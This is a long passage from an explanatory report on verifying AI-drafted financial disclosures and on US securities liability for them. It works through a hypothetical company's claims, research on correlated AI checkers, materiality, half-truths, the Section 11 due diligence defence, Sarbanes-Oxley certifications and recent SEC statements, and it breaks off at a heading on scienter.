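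Some apparent contradictions are harmless. The release may give profit before certain costs while the 10-K gives it after them, or a fact may have changed between the two dates. Agreement between the documents is weak evidence that they are right, especially if the same model wrote both or someone copied one from the other. When they disagree, the company has to check the record to find out which is right.

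A company should check claims for internal consistency separately from checking them against a source, because a source check can miss contradictions. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) gave three small models 300 claims that contradicted themselves. A majority of the models accepted 14% of these claims when each came with a trusted source, and about 1% when it did not. Without sources, however, a majority also rejected almost half of the true claims. The models may have focused on matching the claim to the source and missed the conflict within the claim.

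### Can the model that wrote the draft check it?

Using one model to both draft and check is convenient, but the model may overlook its own mistakes. The most direct evidence comes from *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested six small models on questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh session and without being told which model had given them. For every model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. If a model accepted half of the other models' wrong answers, it would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

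Even with its first answer hidden, the model repeated the same or a compatible error 79% of the time when asked to start again. A fresh session alone is therefore not a reliable safeguard, though larger models that work with text may do better.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested something closer to office work. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, which contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Because the errors were planted, the experiment also cannot show whether a model misses its own mistakes.

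Different models can share mistakes as well. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 entailment questions to nine models from seven families and measured how often they were wrong on the same ones. If *k* models have errors with an average correlation of *r*, their votes carry about as much information as this number of independent votes:

> effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

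Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so some of these errors are close calls.

Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors may overlap more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. The models were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes their three votes equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. If two checkers each missed a third of unsupported claims, that correlation would lead both to miss about 24% of the claims, compared with 11% if their errors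 were independent.

The evidence is more encouraging for checking a document than for choosing between two responses. Peng and colleagues had three leading models check research reports and coding records against specific requirements. The models' errors overlapped by only 16% and 21% on average. At their levels of accuracy, the overlap would be roughly 4% and 7% if their errors were independent, and more than 40% if their errors had a correlation of 0.56. A second model from another company is therefore likely to help check a disclosure, though less than if its errors were independent of the first model's. Asking the same model repeatedly helps less, and most of the gain in that study came within three to five votes.

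Giving checkers better evidence can help more than adding votes. A theoretical paper, *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), recommends changing the source of evidence as well as the model family, because checkers that share blind spots reach a limit that more checks cannot raise. In tests by Zhou and Lin, three small models without source text unanimously accepted 16% of claims with altered numbers. With the right source text, they unanimously accepted none. When a crude keyword search was used to find sources for scientific claims, the models accepted only about 2% of the false claims, but they also rejected about two thirds of the true ones.

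Any checker that had only the customer ledger would probably pass Larkmere's claim about its customers, no matter who built the checker. Giving one checker the ownership file would help more than adding eight others without it.

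## When is a statement that matches the records still misleading in law?

Suppose Larkmere corrects both errors in its draft, which now reads "Revenue rose 10.9% to $412.6 million, driven mainly by services; one customer accounted for 10% or more of revenue." A checker with the ledger and the ownership file would pass all four claims, even though the draft still doesn't mention that the $15.0m services contract has ended. Whether that omission is unlawful depends partly on the kind of document the draft is for.

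### Half-truths and pure omissions

Investors who sue over an annual report usually rely on Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against fraud in buying and selling securities. Paragraph (b) of the rule prohibits untrue statements of material fact. It also prohibits leaving out a material fact if the omission makes the company's other statements misleading. The U.S. Supreme Court set the limits of that second prohibition in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024).

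A Macquarie subsidiary stored bulk liquids, including a fuel oil that typically contains close to 3% sulphur. In 2016, the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a 0.5% sulphur limit for ships' fuel, starting in 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its offering documents. In February 2018, the company announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for this oil was declining, and its shares fell about 41%. Moab, an investor, argued that Macquarie had broken Item 303, an SEC rule that requires companies to describe in their MD&A known trends or uncertainties that have had, or are reasonably likely to have, a material effect on revenue or income.

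The Court held unanimously that investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a violation of Item 303 unless they identify a statement that the omission made misleading. A company that says nothing on a subject makes a pure omission, while one that tells the truth "only so far as it goes" tells a half-truth. In the Court's example, a child who has eaten a whole cake makes a pure omission if he doesn't tell his parents, and tells a half-truth if he says only that he had dessert. Investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over pure omissions, but the SEC can still enforce Item 303 itself.

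Larkmere's corrected sentence looks like a half-truth because it explains the growth but omits the part of the explanation that matters most for next year. An investor would have a good argument but could still lose, since the Court declined to say when a statement becomes misleading in this way. The argument would be weaker if Larkmere had reported the 10.9% without explaining it.

This gives designers of drafting tools an awkward incentive. Deleting "driven mainly by services" would move the draft closer to a pure omission and might reduce the risk of a private fraud suit. But investors would know even less, and Item 303 would probably still require Larkmere to describe the contract.

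An entailment checker looks for records that support a sentence, and the ledger does support this one. To find a half-truth, the checker would also have to look for records that are consistent with the sentence but would change what a reader concludes from it. For Larkmere, that means listing the contracts behind the $28.1m of services growth and finding out which will continue. The ledger has the amounts, but the end dates are in the contract register.

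The checker also needs the text around the sentence. Atleson, Walker and Forni (2026), in *AI Claims and Disclosures*, describe a suit against Qutoutiao, whose app carried news articles. Its IPO documents said that it used AI to identify objectionable content "with a high degree of accuracy", and investors complained that illegal advertisements had appeared on the app. The court dismissed the case because the statement was about screening articles. The statement appeared under the heading "Content Screening Technology", and advertisements had their own section. A program that split the document into atomic claims and dropped the headings would have lost the context that decided the case.

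### Facts that a rule requires

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers registration statements and is stricter. It applies to false statements and half-truths, and also to the omission of a material fact "required to be stated".

| | Rule 10b-5(b) | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Statements connected with buying or selling securities | Registration statements |
| False statement of a material fact | Covered | Covered |
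| Half-truth | Covered | Covered |
| Silence about a material fact that a rule requires | Not covered | Covered |
| Must the investor prove scienter? | Yes | No |

An annual report can come under Section 11 too, if a company incorporates it into a registration statement for a later sale of shares.

A suit against Opendoor, which buys and resells homes, shows how much the last row can matter. Opendoor had said its pricing algorithm could "dynamically adjust to leading market indicators". According to Atleson and colleagues, confidential witnesses called the algorithm "never accurate" and said analysts had instructions to ignore its initial prices. The court found that the investors had not adequately alleged scienter, but it still let their claim over this statement continue because the statement was in Opendoor's IPO documents. The company later settled.

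To check for required facts, a checker needs a list of everything the rules require. Some items are easy to check. For example, a program could search Larkmere's notes for the $46.2m from its major customer and flag the draft if the amount was missing. Item 303 is much harder because "known trends or uncertainties" is a category, not a particular fact. A program that ticked the item after finding any paragraph about trends would pass a draft that never mentioned the contract.

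### Which missing facts matter

Both laws apply only to material facts. The test for materiality comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC and put five of its nominees on TSC's ten-member board. The two companies then asked TSC's shareholders to approve a sale to National, and a shareholder sued over what the companies' proxy statement left out.

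The Supreme Court requires a "substantial likelihood" that the fact *would* matter to a reasonable shareholder who is deciding how to vote. In other words, disclosing the fact would have to significantly change the "total mix" of information available. An appeals court had counted any fact that a shareholder *might* consider important. The Supreme Court thought this was too broad, because managers who feared being sued could bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information".

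A checker therefore needs to read the rest of the document to assess a missing fact. The proxy statement did not mention that National's president was also chairman of TSC's board, but it did disclose the 34% stake and the five directors. Given those disclosures, the Court would not rule that the missing fact was obviously important. Similarly, if Larkmere stated prominently elsewhere in its annual report that the contract had ended, leaving that fact out of one sentence might not matter.

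The TSC case also included a dispute much like the one over 10.9% and 6.9%. The proxy statement referred to a "substantial premium" over the market price of TSC's shares. For common shares, the premium was 22% at the latest market prices, 2% if part of the payment was valued at a bank's lower estimate, and 14% if that estimate was combined with share prices from about a month earlier. All three calculations are correct, so checking the arithmetic could not have settled the dispute. The Court left it for trial.

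In *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court adopted the same test for Rule 10b-5 and applied it to events that might not happen. Basic had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, then agreed to a merger. It argued that talks were immaterial until the two sides had agreed on a price and structure. The Court rejected that cut-off, holding that materiality depends on how likely the merger is and how significant it would be for the company. It reasoned that any test based on a single fact will include too much or too little, according to the opinion reproduced on FindLaw. In *Matrixx* (2011), a case against a drug manufacturer, the Court likewise refused to make materiality depend on whether reports of harm were statistically significant, as the law firm Proskauer explains.

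Some accountants use a cut-off of their own and treat errors below 5% as immaterial. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) accepts this only as a first step. Larkmere's contract shows why, because $15.0m is just 3.6% of revenue but 37% of the growth. The bulletin is about misstatements in financial statements, and Larkmere's statements are correct, but its reasons why a small amount can matter also make sense for omissions. They include whether an error:

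- hides a change in earnings or another trend
- hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations
- turns a loss into a profit
- affects compliance with a loan agreement
- increases managers' pay, for example by triggering a bonus.

If Larkmere's revenue had grown 9% the year before, the contract would make a slowdown to 6.9% look like an acceleration to 10.9%. A program can test for several of these effects, but only if someone gives it the analysts' forecasts, the loan terms and the bonus plan.

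### Opinions without a basis

Companies often write "we believe" before statements they cannot prove. In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court explained how Section 11 treats these opinions. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued Omnicare over alleged kickbacks from drug makers.

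The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But "we believe" does state as fact that the speaker holds the belief. The sentence can also make other factual claims, as in "we believe our televisions are the sharpest because we use a patented technology". If the company has no such patent, the sentence contains a false statement of fact.

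An opinion can also mislead if the company leaves out facts about its basis. Investors reading "we believe our conduct is lawful" would expect the company to have made some meaningful legal inquiry. If it had never consulted a lawyer, or its lawyers had advised the opposite, the sentence could mislead them even if the managers were sincere. But a company does not have to disclose every doubt. In the Court's example, leaving out one junior lawyer's doubts about a practice does not make the opinion misleading when six senior lawyers approved it.

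To check an opinion, a checker needs evidence of who formed it, what they looked at, and what contrary advice or data they had. AI drafting makes this evidence more important, because a model can write "we believe demand for services remains strong" before anyone at Larkmere has considered the question. The provenance record for an opinion should therefore name a person who holds it and list that person's reasons. Software can check that the record exists and search for contrary evidence, such as a forecast of falling sales. A person would still have to decide whether that evidence is more like one junior lawyer's doubt or the advice of the whole legal department.

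The level of detail in an opinion can also make it misleading. The Supreme Court noted that "I believe we have 1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" suggests a more careful count than "enough supply on hand to meet demand". If a model adds a precise number to make an opinion more convincing, the opinion may imply an investigation that nobody carried out.

### Forecasts and the safe harbour

Suppose the model adds "We expect services to grow at a similar rate next year." No record can confirm this, because next year's sales have not happened. In the US, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives companies some protection for such statements through a safe harbour.

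In a private lawsuit, the safe harbour protects a forward-looking statement if the company identifies it as forward-looking and accompanies it with meaningful cautionary language that names important factors that could make actual results materially different. Such a statement is also protected if it is immaterial, or if the investor can't prove that whoever made it actually knew it was false. The safe harbour does not cover IPOs or financial statements prepared under US accounting rules, and it does not bind the SEC.

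A generic warning such as "our customers may reduce their spending" would add little protection to Larkmere's forecast. A specific warning, such as "A contract that supplied $15.0m of services revenue has ended, and we do not expect to replace it," would show investors why services might not grow at the same rate. Models can produce any number of generic warnings, and a checker that tests only whether a warning is present would accept them.

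Warnings can also mislead. If Larkmere wrote that it "could lose large contracts" when it had already lost one, investors would think the loss was only a possibility. In a 2015 case about Harman International, a federal appeals court held that cautionary language is not meaningful if it is misleading in light of historical facts. Investors are now making similar arguments about AI. Atleson and colleagues list allegations that companies presented AI-related risks as possibilities when they had already happened.

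A checker reviewing a forecast should first separate the prediction from any statement about the present. In "demand is strong and we expect it to continue", the first three words describe the present. The checker should then match each forecast with a specific warning and search the records for signs that the risk it describes has already occurred.

The company also has to keep track of its forecasts after publishing them. It has to correct a statement that was wrong when made, but courts disagree about whether it must update a forecast that was sound at the time, as Atleson and colleagues explain. Software could help by storing each forecast with its assumptions and alerting someone when an assumption no longer holds.

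### When the record itself is wrong

A draft that matches the ledger repeats any error in it, such as the January sale that Larkmere's clerk booked in December. Suppose that sale was worth $0.8m, so true revenue for the year was $411.8m. The error is only 0.2% of revenue, but if analysts had expected $412.0m, it would hide that Larkmere missed their forecast. The SEC bulletin lists this as one of the reasons for treating a small error as material.

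Under Section 11, an issuer can be liable even for an innocent misstatement. Public companies have a separate duty to keep books that reflect their transactions accurately and "in reasonable detail", and to maintain internal accounting controls. According to the SEC bulletin, this duty does not depend on materiality, so some errors can break the law even when they are too small to matter to investors. Insignificant errors from the normal running of a system generally don't break the law, but deliberately recording small errors to "manage" earnings may.

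To find the clerk's mistake, a checker would need evidence from outside the ledger, such as delivery notes, bank receipts or a confirmation from the customer. Software can compare these with the ledger and flag a sale recorded in December for goods delivered in January. Although this is mainly work for accountants and auditors, a drafting team can report the errors it notices. It should also keep a running total of them, because the SEC bulletin tells companies to consider misstatements separately and together. Overstated revenue can be material even if costs are overstated by the same amount and profit is unchanged.

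### Finding what a draft leaves out

Current tools do little of this work. GauntletScore, VeriFin and FinGround all start from a claim or answer that someone has written, so they have nothing to check when a draft leaves something out. FinGround looks up rules, but only to verify regulatory claims in the text. No published test of these systems measures how often they find a material omission in a company's draft.

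FinVerify comes closer, because it used Texas Instruments' own list of current assets to catch the missing inventory. The same method works wherever an independent list shows what should be present. Another approach is to ask questions that a complete text should answer, as Torroba Hennigen and colleagues did to test generated obituaries. Larkmere could ask whether any single contract explains much of its growth and whether that contract will continue, neither of which a reader can learn from the corrected sentence.

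Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues tested a simpler version of the problem in *AbsenceBench* (2025). They gave models an original text and a copy with parts removed, then asked what was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an F1 score of only 69.6%. Newer models may do much better, and ordinary software can already compare two texts line by line. Disclosures are different because an annual report is supposed to leave out almost everything in the company's records, so a checker could correctly list millions of omitted facts without helping anyone.

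Choosing among those facts requires a judgement of materiality, and there is good reason to doubt that software can make it. In *TSC*, the Supreme Court said that materiality requires "delicate assessments" of what a reasonable shareholder would infer. The accounting standard-setter quoted in the SEC bulletin concluded that only people with "all the facts" can properly make such judgements. If a model labelled an omission immaterial, no court would have to accept that label.

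But a program can help without making that decision, by ranking omissions for people to judge. For a claim about growth, it could remove each contract's contribution in turn and see how much the result changes:

> growth without a contract = (change in total revenue − change from that contract) ÷ last year's total revenue

For the contract that ended, this gives (40.7 − 15.0) ÷ 371.9, or 6.9%. The program could then list ended contracts with a large effect first. For uncertain events, it could multiply the amount at stake by the probability, so that a 40% chance of losing $20m would rank as $8m. *Basic* calls for weighing probability against magnitude but doesn't prescribe multiplication, so the result should determine only the order in which people read the items.

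Ranking by size would put a small illegal payment near the bottom, even though the SEC bulletin also lists concealing an unlawful transaction as a reason to treat a small error as material. Such items need their own list, whatever their amount. Any cut-off also acts as a materiality judgement, because if reviewers read only the first 50 items, nobody considers the 51st. A company can test its cut-off by having someone read a random sample of the items below it.

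## Who is liable for a wrong filing when nobody meant to deceive?

Suppose Larkmere files its original claim that "no customer accounted for 10% or more of revenue". The model took the claim from the customer ledger, an assistant controller compared it with the same ledger, and nobody opened the file showing that two of the buyers have the same owner. The claim is false, and several US laws apply even though everyone believed it. The laws differ mainly in who can bring a case and how much care is enough to avoid liability.

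### The company under Section 11

Investors who bought securities under a registration statement can sue under Section 11 if it contained a material misstatement when it took effect. In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held that investors can also sue for fraud over such a statement, because the two kinds of claim are so different. A fraud claim requires scienter, but under Section 11 an investor "need only show a material misstatement or omission". The Court called the issuer's liability "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements". Larkmere therefore could not defend itself by showing that a model made the mistake, or that the other 999 claims in the document were right.

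The text of Section 11, in the U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, does limit what investors can recover. Someone who knew that the statement was false gets nothing. Investors must sue within a year of when they found the error or should have found it, and within three years of the offering. The basic calculation is:

> damages per share = price paid (up to the offering price) − value when the investor sues

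If an investor sold the shares before suing, the sale price is used instead of the shares' value when the suit was filed. Suppose Larkmere sold five million new shares at $20 and they were worth $14 when investors sued. The damages would be $6 a share, or $30m if every buyer still held the shares and joined the suit. Larkmere could reduce this by proving that something other than the wrong filing caused part of the fall. If it proved that $4 of the $6 came from a general drop in technology shares, the damages would be $10m.

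Investors also have to show that their shares came from the faulty registration statement, as the Supreme Court held in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023). Larkmere already had shares on the market, so someone who bought on the stock exchange might not be able to prove that they got new ones.

### The due diligence defence

Investors can also sue everyone who signed the registration statement, every director (even one who did not sign), the underwriters and certain experts. Unlike the issuer, these people have a due diligence defence, which they must prove. What a director or underwriter has to prove depends on the part of the document:

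| Part of the registration statement | What the director or underwriter must prove |
|---|---|
| Written on an expert's authority, such as the audited accounts | They had no reasonable ground to believe that it was untrue or misleading, and did not believe so |
| Everything else, such as the MD&A | After a reasonable investigation, they had reasonable ground to believe that it was true and complete, and did believe so |

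An expert has to prove that they reasonably investigated their own part of the filing. In every case, "reasonably" means as a prudent person would when managing their own property.

The leading case is *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corporation* (1968), from a federal trial court in New York. BarChris, which built bowling alleys, sold bonds in 1961 and went bankrupt the following year. Its registration statement gave an order backlog of $6.9m, but the correct figure was $2.4m. None of the directors or underwriters proved the due diligence defence for the parts of the statement outside the audited accounts.

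The directors' excuses resemble those that people might give for an AI draft. Two of the founders had little education and may never have read the document. The judge held that a director's liability does not depend on whether he read or understood what he signed. Another director had joined about a month before the bond sale, but the judge held that Section 11 applies to a director "no matter how new he is". A third, the company's outside lawyer, had drafted much of the document from what the managers told him. The judge expected him to check "matters easily verifiable", such as whether the contracts existed, but not to carry out an audit.

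Investors sued that lawyer because he was a director who had signed. *When Artificial Intelligence Gets It Wrong*, an article by the law firm Hamilton & Associates, says that the issuer and its counsel remain liable for AI errors. But investors cannot use Section 11 to sue lawyers who only draft a registration statement.

The underwriters had asked sensible questions and accepted the answers. The judge ruled that they had to make "some reasonable attempt to verify the data submitted to them", and that accurately repeating the company's data was not enough. An automatic check against the company's records has the same weakness, because it also relies on the company's data. Larkmere's underwriters could match every figure to the customer ledger and still fail to prove the defence if they never asked whether any of the buyers were related.

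LexPlug's study guide *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corporation* describes the standard as a sliding scale that is strictest for insiders but still requires outside directors and underwriters to investigate. According to the *Alberta Law Review* article *Recent Developments Under Securities Regulations in the United States*, the decision also made securities offerings more expensive because lawyers, accountants and underwriters began to examine companies more closely.

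### Red flags

The standard for an expert's part is easier to meet, but directors and underwriters still cannot ignore warning signs. WorldCom, a telecoms company, sold about $17bn of bonds in 2000 and 2001 before collapsing in an accounting fraud. It had hidden much of what it paid to use other companies' phone lines. The underwriters argued that they had relied on the auditor, Arthur Andersen. In *In re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2004), a federal judge in New York refused to rule in their favour without a trial.

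The underwriters could rely on Andersen's audit of the annual accounts unless they had seen red flags, meaning facts that would make a reasonable person doubt the figures. WorldCom had reported spending a smaller share of its revenue on phone lines than its competitors AT&T and Sprint did, and the judge held that a jury could treat this as a red flag.

The quarterly accounts were unaudited, and Andersen had covered them only in comfort letters. The judge held that these letters did not make the quarterly figures an expert's part of the filing, so the underwriters needed to have done a reasonable investigation of their own. The underwriters settled before the trial ended, and investors recovered more than $6bn from all the defendants combined.

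A warning from an AI checker could also count as a red flag. If Larkmere's underwriters received a warning that two large buyers shared an address and nobody followed it up, the underwriters would find it harder to argue that they had no reason to doubt the audited note on customers.

### Can a model be the expert?

Directors and underwriters can rely on an expert's part of a registration statement without investigating, as long as they see no red flags. The wording of Section 11 makes it very unlikely that AI-written text counts as such a part. It covers accountants, engineers, appraisers and any other "person whose profession gives authority to a statement made by him", and a model is not a person and has no profession. The registration statement must also name the expert as having prepared or certified that part, with the expert's consent, which a model cannot legally give. Section 7 of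 the same Act and the SEC's Rule 436 require the company to file that consent in writing.

In *BarChris*, some defendants made a similar argument, that the whole registration statement was an expert's work because lawyers had prepared it. The judge rejected this as "an unreasonable construction of the statute". If drafting by a qualified lawyer does not make text an expert's work, drafting by a model almost certainly does not either.

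The model's supplier could try to act as the expert, since companies can be experts and audit firms routinely give their consent. But the supplier would be agreeing to let investors sue it over that text, and a court might not regard selling software as the required kind of profession. No court seems to have ruled on this.

Human experts can still use AI. If Larkmere's auditor used a model in its audit and then signed the audit report, the audited accounts would still be an expert's part. The auditor would have to show that its investigation, including its use of the model, was reasonable.

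Larkmere could also lose the benefit of having an expert if it asks a model to summarise the expert's work. Suppose an appraiser valued a building at $30m to $40m, and the model wrote that the appraiser had valued it at $40m. Under Section 11, experts can avoid liability for a part of a filing that does not fairly represent their statement, so the appraiser could use that defence, but Larkmere would still be liable for the summary.

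### Sellers and negligence

Section 12(a)(2) applies to anyone who sells securities through a false or misleading prospectus or oral communication. The Supreme Court has limited the section to public offerings. A buyer who wins can return the securities and get the price back with interest, less any income received from them. The seller can avoid liability by proving that they did not know about the error and could not have discovered it with reasonable care.

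An issuer can also use this defence, but not against a Section 11 claim over the registration statement. The defence would matter more if Larkmere's managers had repeated the false claim from an AI-written script while presenting the share sale to investors.

The SEC can also bring a case under Section 17(a), which covers fraud and false statements in selling securities. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the salespeople at a brokerage had told customers false things about a lawn-care company, and the SEC sued their supervisor for failing to stop them. The Supreme Court held that the state of mind depends on the paragraph:

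- **17(a)(1)**, on schemes to defraud, requires scienter.
- **17(a)(2)**, on obtaining money or property through a false or misleading statement, does not.
- **17(a)(3)**, on business practices that operate as a fraud on buyers, does not.

The Court based this on the wording. Paragraph (2) contains nothing that suggests intent, and paragraph (3) is about the effect on investors. Negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, is enough to violate either. At Larkmere, the SEC could ask who decided which records the model would receive, and why the ownership file was left out. Most courts do not let investors sue under Section 17(a).

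### Reports, books and controls

Those laws apply to sales of securities. Public companies also have continuing duties under Section 13 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which the SEC enforces. Their annual and quarterly reports must be accurate and include any further material information needed to keep them from being misleading. In *SEC v. McNulty* (1998), a federal appeals court held that the SEC does not have to prove scienter in a civil case over these duties.

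Section 13 also contains two duties dating from 1977: to keep accurate books and to maintain internal accounting controls. The controls must give reasonable assurance that, for example, managers have authorised each transaction and staff have recorded it properly. For both duties, "reasonable" means the level that would satisfy prudent officials running their own affairs.

A report can contain a false sentence even when the books are correct. Larkmere's ledger correctly lists two buyers and what each one paid, so the mistake about common ownership is in the report. When a clerk booked a January sale in December, the error was in the books, as it would be if a model had made the entry. Such errors may become more common, since companies also use generative AI to gather information for journal entries, according to press reports cited in the PCAOB's *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency*.

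It is less clear whether a company's internal accounting controls must cover a model that only writes text. In *SEC v. SolarWinds* (2024), a federal judge in New York ruled that these controls cover only financial accounting and dismissed a claim about cybersecurity. By that reasoning, a model that writes the MD&A would probably fall under disclosure controls instead.

### What the officers certify

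Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each annual and quarterly report in two ways.

Section 302 requires the civil certification. Each officer certifies that they have reviewed the report and that, "based on my knowledge", it contains no material misstatement and the financial information fairly presents the company's condition. An officer who did not know about Larkmere's related buyers could truthfully sign that part. But the officers also certify that they have designed disclosure controls, or had others design them, and have evaluated whether they work. If nobody had evaluated the controls over the AI drafting tool, that part of the certification could be false even if the officers believed everything in the report. A federal appeals court held in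 *SEC v. Jensen* (2016) that the SEC can sue officers over false certifications.

Section 906 sets out the criminal certification, in which officers certify that the report fully complies with the reporting rules and fairly presents the company's condition and results. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet this standard faces up to $1m in fines and ten years in prison, or up to $5m and twenty years if the violation is wilful. An honest mistake is not a crime under this section, whether a model or a person made it.

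Executives can also lose pay without being at fault. Under SEC rules from 2022, a listed company that has to restate its accounts must recover any bonus that its executives received only because of the wrong figures. The misdated sale could trigger this if it pushed revenue past a bonus target and Larkmere had to restate its accounts. Correcting the customer claim would not change revenue or profit, so executives would normally keep their bonuses.

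| Provision | Who can be liable | State of mind | Defence | What AI drafting changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 11, issuer | The company selling the securities | None | No due diligence defence | Nothing in the legal test |
| Section 11, others | Signers, directors, underwriters, named experts | None for the investor to prove | Due diligence | AI-written text needs investigation like any other non-expert part |
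| Section 12(a)(2) | Sellers in a public offering | None for the investor to prove | Reasonable care | Sellers may have to show how they checked AI-written sales material |
| Section 17(a)(2) and (3) | Anyone who breaks them in selling securities | Negligence | Having taken reasonable care | Choosing or supervising the tool carelessly could be negligent |
| Section 13, reports | The company | None in SEC civil cases | No due diligence defence | Nothing in the legal test |
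| Section 13, books and controls | The company | None in SEC civil cases | Records and controls were reasonable | Matters most if a model makes accounting entries |
| Section 302 certification | Chief executive and finance chief | Part of it depends on what the officer knew | The certification was true | Controls have to cover the drafting tool |
| Section 906 certification | Chief executive and finance chief | Knowing or wilful | The officer did not know | An officer who knows that AI-written text is false cannot blame the model |

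### Larkmere's customer claim in a prospectus

If Larkmere made the claim in a prospectus for new shares, investors could sue under Section 11. They would have to prove that the claim was material. It probably was, because the accounting rules required Larkmere to disclose the customer and losing that customer would remove 11.2% of revenue. Larkmere itself would have no due diligence defence.

The directors' position is more complicated because the same mistake would probably appear in two places. The MD&A would say there was no major customer, and the notes to the audited accounts would fail to disclose one. Directors could rely on the auditor for the notes unless they had seen a red flag, but for the MD&A they would have to show that they had investigated. A director could therefore have a defence for the notes and still be liable for the same mistake in the MD&A. The auditor could be liable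 only for the accounts it had audited.

The finance chief would probably have the weakest defence, since the ownership file was inside the company. An outside director could argue that nobody had mentioned it. But whether any of the company's large customers are related is a simple question, and a court might well consider the answer easy to check.

Companies normally insure their directors and officers against claims of this kind, but some policies now exclude losses connected with AI. An article by lawyers in National Law Review warns that even a narrow exclusion could rule out coverage for an ordinary securities claim if AI had supplied or refined the information behind it.

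### The same claim in an annual report

If the claim appeared only in Larkmere's annual report, it would be much harder for investors to sue. They would usually have to prove scienter under Rule 10b-5. They could also sue under Section 18 of the Exchange Act, but only if they had relied on the statement when buying or selling at a price it had affected. A defendant can avoid liability under Section 18 by proving good faith and that they did not know the statement was false. Everyone at Larkmere who believed the ledger could probably prove both.

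The SEC could still act against Larkmere for filing an inaccurate report. It could also examine why the ownership file never reached the people who drafted and checked the sentence, and whether the officers had properly evaluated the disclosure controls.

Section 11 could still apply if Larkmere sold new shares before correcting the claim, because many established companies incorporate their latest annual report into the registration statement.

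### Cases and SEC statements so far

As of early December 2026, no court decision or SEC order appears to concern a false AI-drafted statement in a company's filing. Such a case would be easy to miss, because a complaint does not have to identify who or what wrote a sentence, and a company has little reason to mention AI drafting in a settlement.

Many lawsuits concern what companies say about their own AI. Shah, Riper and Nasta, in *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025*, count 51 class actions filed from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 33 accused companies of exaggerating their AI, 18 accused them of failing to disclose its risks or limitations, and 6 involved algorithms that did not work as intended. Some cases fit more than one group. The count doesn't rule out lawsuits over AI-written text, because it includes only cases that fit at least one of these three groups.

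The SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, is also watching for scams that use AI to deceive people on social media and for companies that do not properly disclose how they use AI, according to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*. Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the SEC announced a new enforcement unit for accounting and financial reporting cases. That unit's work could include a case over an AI-drafted filing.

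In March 2026, the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said the agency was considering guidance on AI in disclosure controls and internal controls, according to KPMG's *Q&A with Kurt Hohl, SEC chief accountant*. *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting* (Ho, 2026) reports that in June a deputy chief accountant, Michal Dusza, expected the staff to issue reminders rather than detailed rules because the tools were changing so quickly. It also reports that Dusza questioned whether managers understood the AI inside services they bought from other companies.

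SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl published a statement on the responsible use of "super intelligence" in financial reporting on 3 December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The Chinese news report *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (观点新媒体, 2026) describes its main points. Managers remain responsible for the accuracy of the financial statements and for internal controls, and they cannot shift that responsibility to a technology supplier. Until managers have shown that a system is reliable, they should have people review its output more closely. After that, they may gradually stop checking every output as it appears, but people must still oversee the system's design, use, output and monitoring.

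The statement is the clearest sign of how the SEC's accounting staff view AI in financial reporting, but it does not change the law or bind a court. It also focuses on financial statements and internal controls, so it does not settle how closely someone must check a sentence in the MD&A.

In the first Section 11 case over an AI-drafted filing, the use of AI might come up only after the suit has begun, when a director or underwriter tries to prove that they investigated.

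## Can there be fraud when no person knew the statement was false?

If Larkmere's customer claim appears only in its annual report, investors will usually have to sue under Rule 10b-5. They must prove a false or misleading statement of material fact, scienter, a connection with buying or selling securities, reliance, and a loss caused by the statement. The SEC must also prove scienter when it sues under this rule, as the Supreme Court held in *Aaron*.

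This rule is hard to apply to a sentence that a model wrote and nobody read carefully. A person who writes a false sentence usually knows it is false or believes it is true, but a model's sentence can reach investors before anyone at the company has formed a belief about it.

### Intent, recklessness and carelessness

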